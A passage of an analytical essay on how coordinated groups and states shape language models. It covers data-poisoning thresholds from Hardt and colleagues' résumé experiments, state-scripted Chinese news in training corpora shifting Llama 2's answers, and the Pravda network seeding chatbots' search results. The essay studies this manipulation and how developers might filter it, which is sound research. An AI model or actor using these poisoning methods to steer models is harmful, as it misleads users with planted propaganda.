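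Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a small language model that tagged each résumé with skills. When the group could change both the text and the tags, it reliably controlled the model's output by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to change about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen tag, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not consistently make that tag the model's first choice.

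The group of 125 people did well because almost nobody else's data had the feature, so these results do not mean that a group of that size could change a chatbot's stance on immigration. The last term of the bound, *ξ*, multiplied by (1 − *α*) / *α*, is roughly the amount of other people's data with the feature divided by the group's. If 1% of the ordinary data concerns immigration and *Δ* is 1, the group must supply about 9% of the whole corpus for a 90% guarantee, which is ten times as much as everyone else has written on the subject. If the two sides are nearly level, with a *Δ* of 0.1, about 1% of the corpus is enough. Small groups should therefore have most influence on obscure subjects and closely contested questions.

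The formula gives a guarantee, so a group might succeed with less data. But it describes a classifier that picks a single label, whereas a language model can give different answers at different times. It also leaves out post-training and filtering. If a group supplies 1% of the collected data, and a filter keeps 10% of its text and 30% of everyone else's, its share of the mixture falls to about 0.34%. In the first example, that would lower the guarantee from 90% to 70%.

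Contributors can do more if they see the model during training and adapt their data in response. Hardt and colleagues show that such a group can move a model step by step towards a target, provided that everyone else's data doesn't pull too strongly against it along the way. They give federated learning as a typical setting. Data holders in a federated scheme, including hostile ones, may therefore have more influence than people who hand over their text once.

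Later theory covers multiple groups. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that success depends on the groups' sizes and on how closely their aims align. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies groups trying to influence a model that a firm trains with differential privacy, and cites research in which a group's success depends partly on the learning algorithm. Since differential privacy limits the effect of each record, it would presumably weaken a small group's influence, even if the firm adopted it only to protect people's data.

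People also need a reason to join. In Hardt and colleagues' account, each member pays a cost *c* and gets a benefit *S*, while somebody who stays out still gets a share *γ* of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

*S* > *c* / (1 − *γ*).

With a cost of 0.1 and a *γ* of 0.5, the group's success must exceed 0.2. With a *γ* of 0.95, it would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because success cannot be greater than 1. A model's stance on climate policy affects all its users, whether or not they took part, so *γ* is close to 1. Volunteers may still take part out of conviction. A government doesn't have to rely on conviction, because it can pay people to write text, or order newspapers to print it.

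### State-backed text in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that an organised supplier can influence models it doesn't own. It compares about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

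Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the researchers gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of distinctive phrases from the state's news. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text. The developers therefore probably trained on such material, though the models could have learned the phrases from other pages that quoted them.

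Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents, followed by standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web text. The effect was on values rather than skill, and it survived post-training. But Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the 6,400 articles probably changed its answers more than they would change those of a leading commercial model.

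The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on other subjects. An audit also covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In those with less press freedom, models tended to favour the government more in the country's main language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

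These comparisons are correlational, and only the Llama experiment changed the training text directly. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons other than state media. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the combined results. They also think the influence so far has been indirect and probably unintended.

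They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a large amount of consistently worded text in a language that few other countries use and that training data cover poorly. This might apply to Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, for which Li and colleagues found that state-funded outlets supplied 17.8%, 8.3% and 7.8% of the pages in their corpus, compared with only 0.2% for Chinese. Most of those Uyghur and Belarusian pages came from controlled outlets. However, these figures cover only the outlets' own websites. In Waight and colleagues' study, just 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording reached the corpus through other pages.

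By the test of two ranges, state-backed text shows that contributors can have a considerable range, but there is no sign that the developer's range has narrowed. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the difference between languages through extensive fine-tuning or by translating questions behind the scenes, though neither would necessarily remove the state's influence.

### Text that reaches chatbots through live search

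Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a page can affect an answer without being in the training data. Reports about the Pravda network often confuse influence through search with influence through training. The network's roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

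The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, as The Decoder reported. NewsGuard said the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza attributed this to training data in the headline of *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard statement it quoted was about chatbots' "retrieved data".

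*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found a much weaker effect. In April 2025 the researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 prompts, repeating them in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, in answers to very specific prompts on topics that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers blame these "data voids" for the citations and see little evidence of successful grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, withholding its full set of prompts, and counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

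Their own study used only 13 prompts, all in English, so its 5% is a rough figure. The two explanations are compatible, because a state can fill a data void on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that some voids may be artificial, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them. Most users will rarely ask about such obscure stories, but someone who does may get an answer based on whatever the network has published. A company can fix this by dropping the site from its search results, which is much faster than fixing a problem in the training data.

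Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, and let the models consult state media before answering. Consulting one country's outlets moved answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Consulting outlets from all the claimants reduced any one government's influence and made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

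### Open supply and gatekeeping

Combining data from rival suppliers works best if they supply similar amounts. In Li and colleagues' case study of the war in Ukraine, Russian state-controlled outlets had 215,984 English-language articles and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. A shared dataset that accepted everything would contain over fifty times as many Russian articles as Ukrainian ones. The company would have less influence over the balance of opinion, but Russia's government would gain more influence than ordinary contributors would.

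Even a small amount of hostile data can affect a model, so the organisers of an open dataset have good reason to check what people send. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filters for Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law suppresses opposing views, such as the war and LGBT rights. It argues that censorship makes this text one-sided, and that a model trained on it without filtering would absorb the state's position. The concern is reasonable, but the developer still has to decide which subjects are distorted and which documents express a state's view. A developer could use the same method to remove opinions that people hold freely.

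The available filters are also imprecise. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of finding Russian propaganda in search results. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported propaganda claims, because mainstream sites carried such content too. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, which combines the share of propaganda it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If those two rates were equal, the model would miss 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of the documents it flagged would not be propaganda. Smaller models often misclassified documents about a propaganda claim as endorsing it, so a developer using them might delete journalism that debunks the claim.

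A dataset's organisers could use safeguards that need less judgment about opinions, such as capping the share of text from any one publisher or removing duplicates. But a cap would miss state wording that has spread to thousands of other sites. Removing duplicates would also miss some of it, since Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million matches in a corpus whose creators had already done so. Developers that want to catch the rest will need to judge content. They could limit their own discretion by publishing their criteria and letting suppliers they exclude appeal to an outside body, but detailed criteria would also help propagandists write text that meets them.
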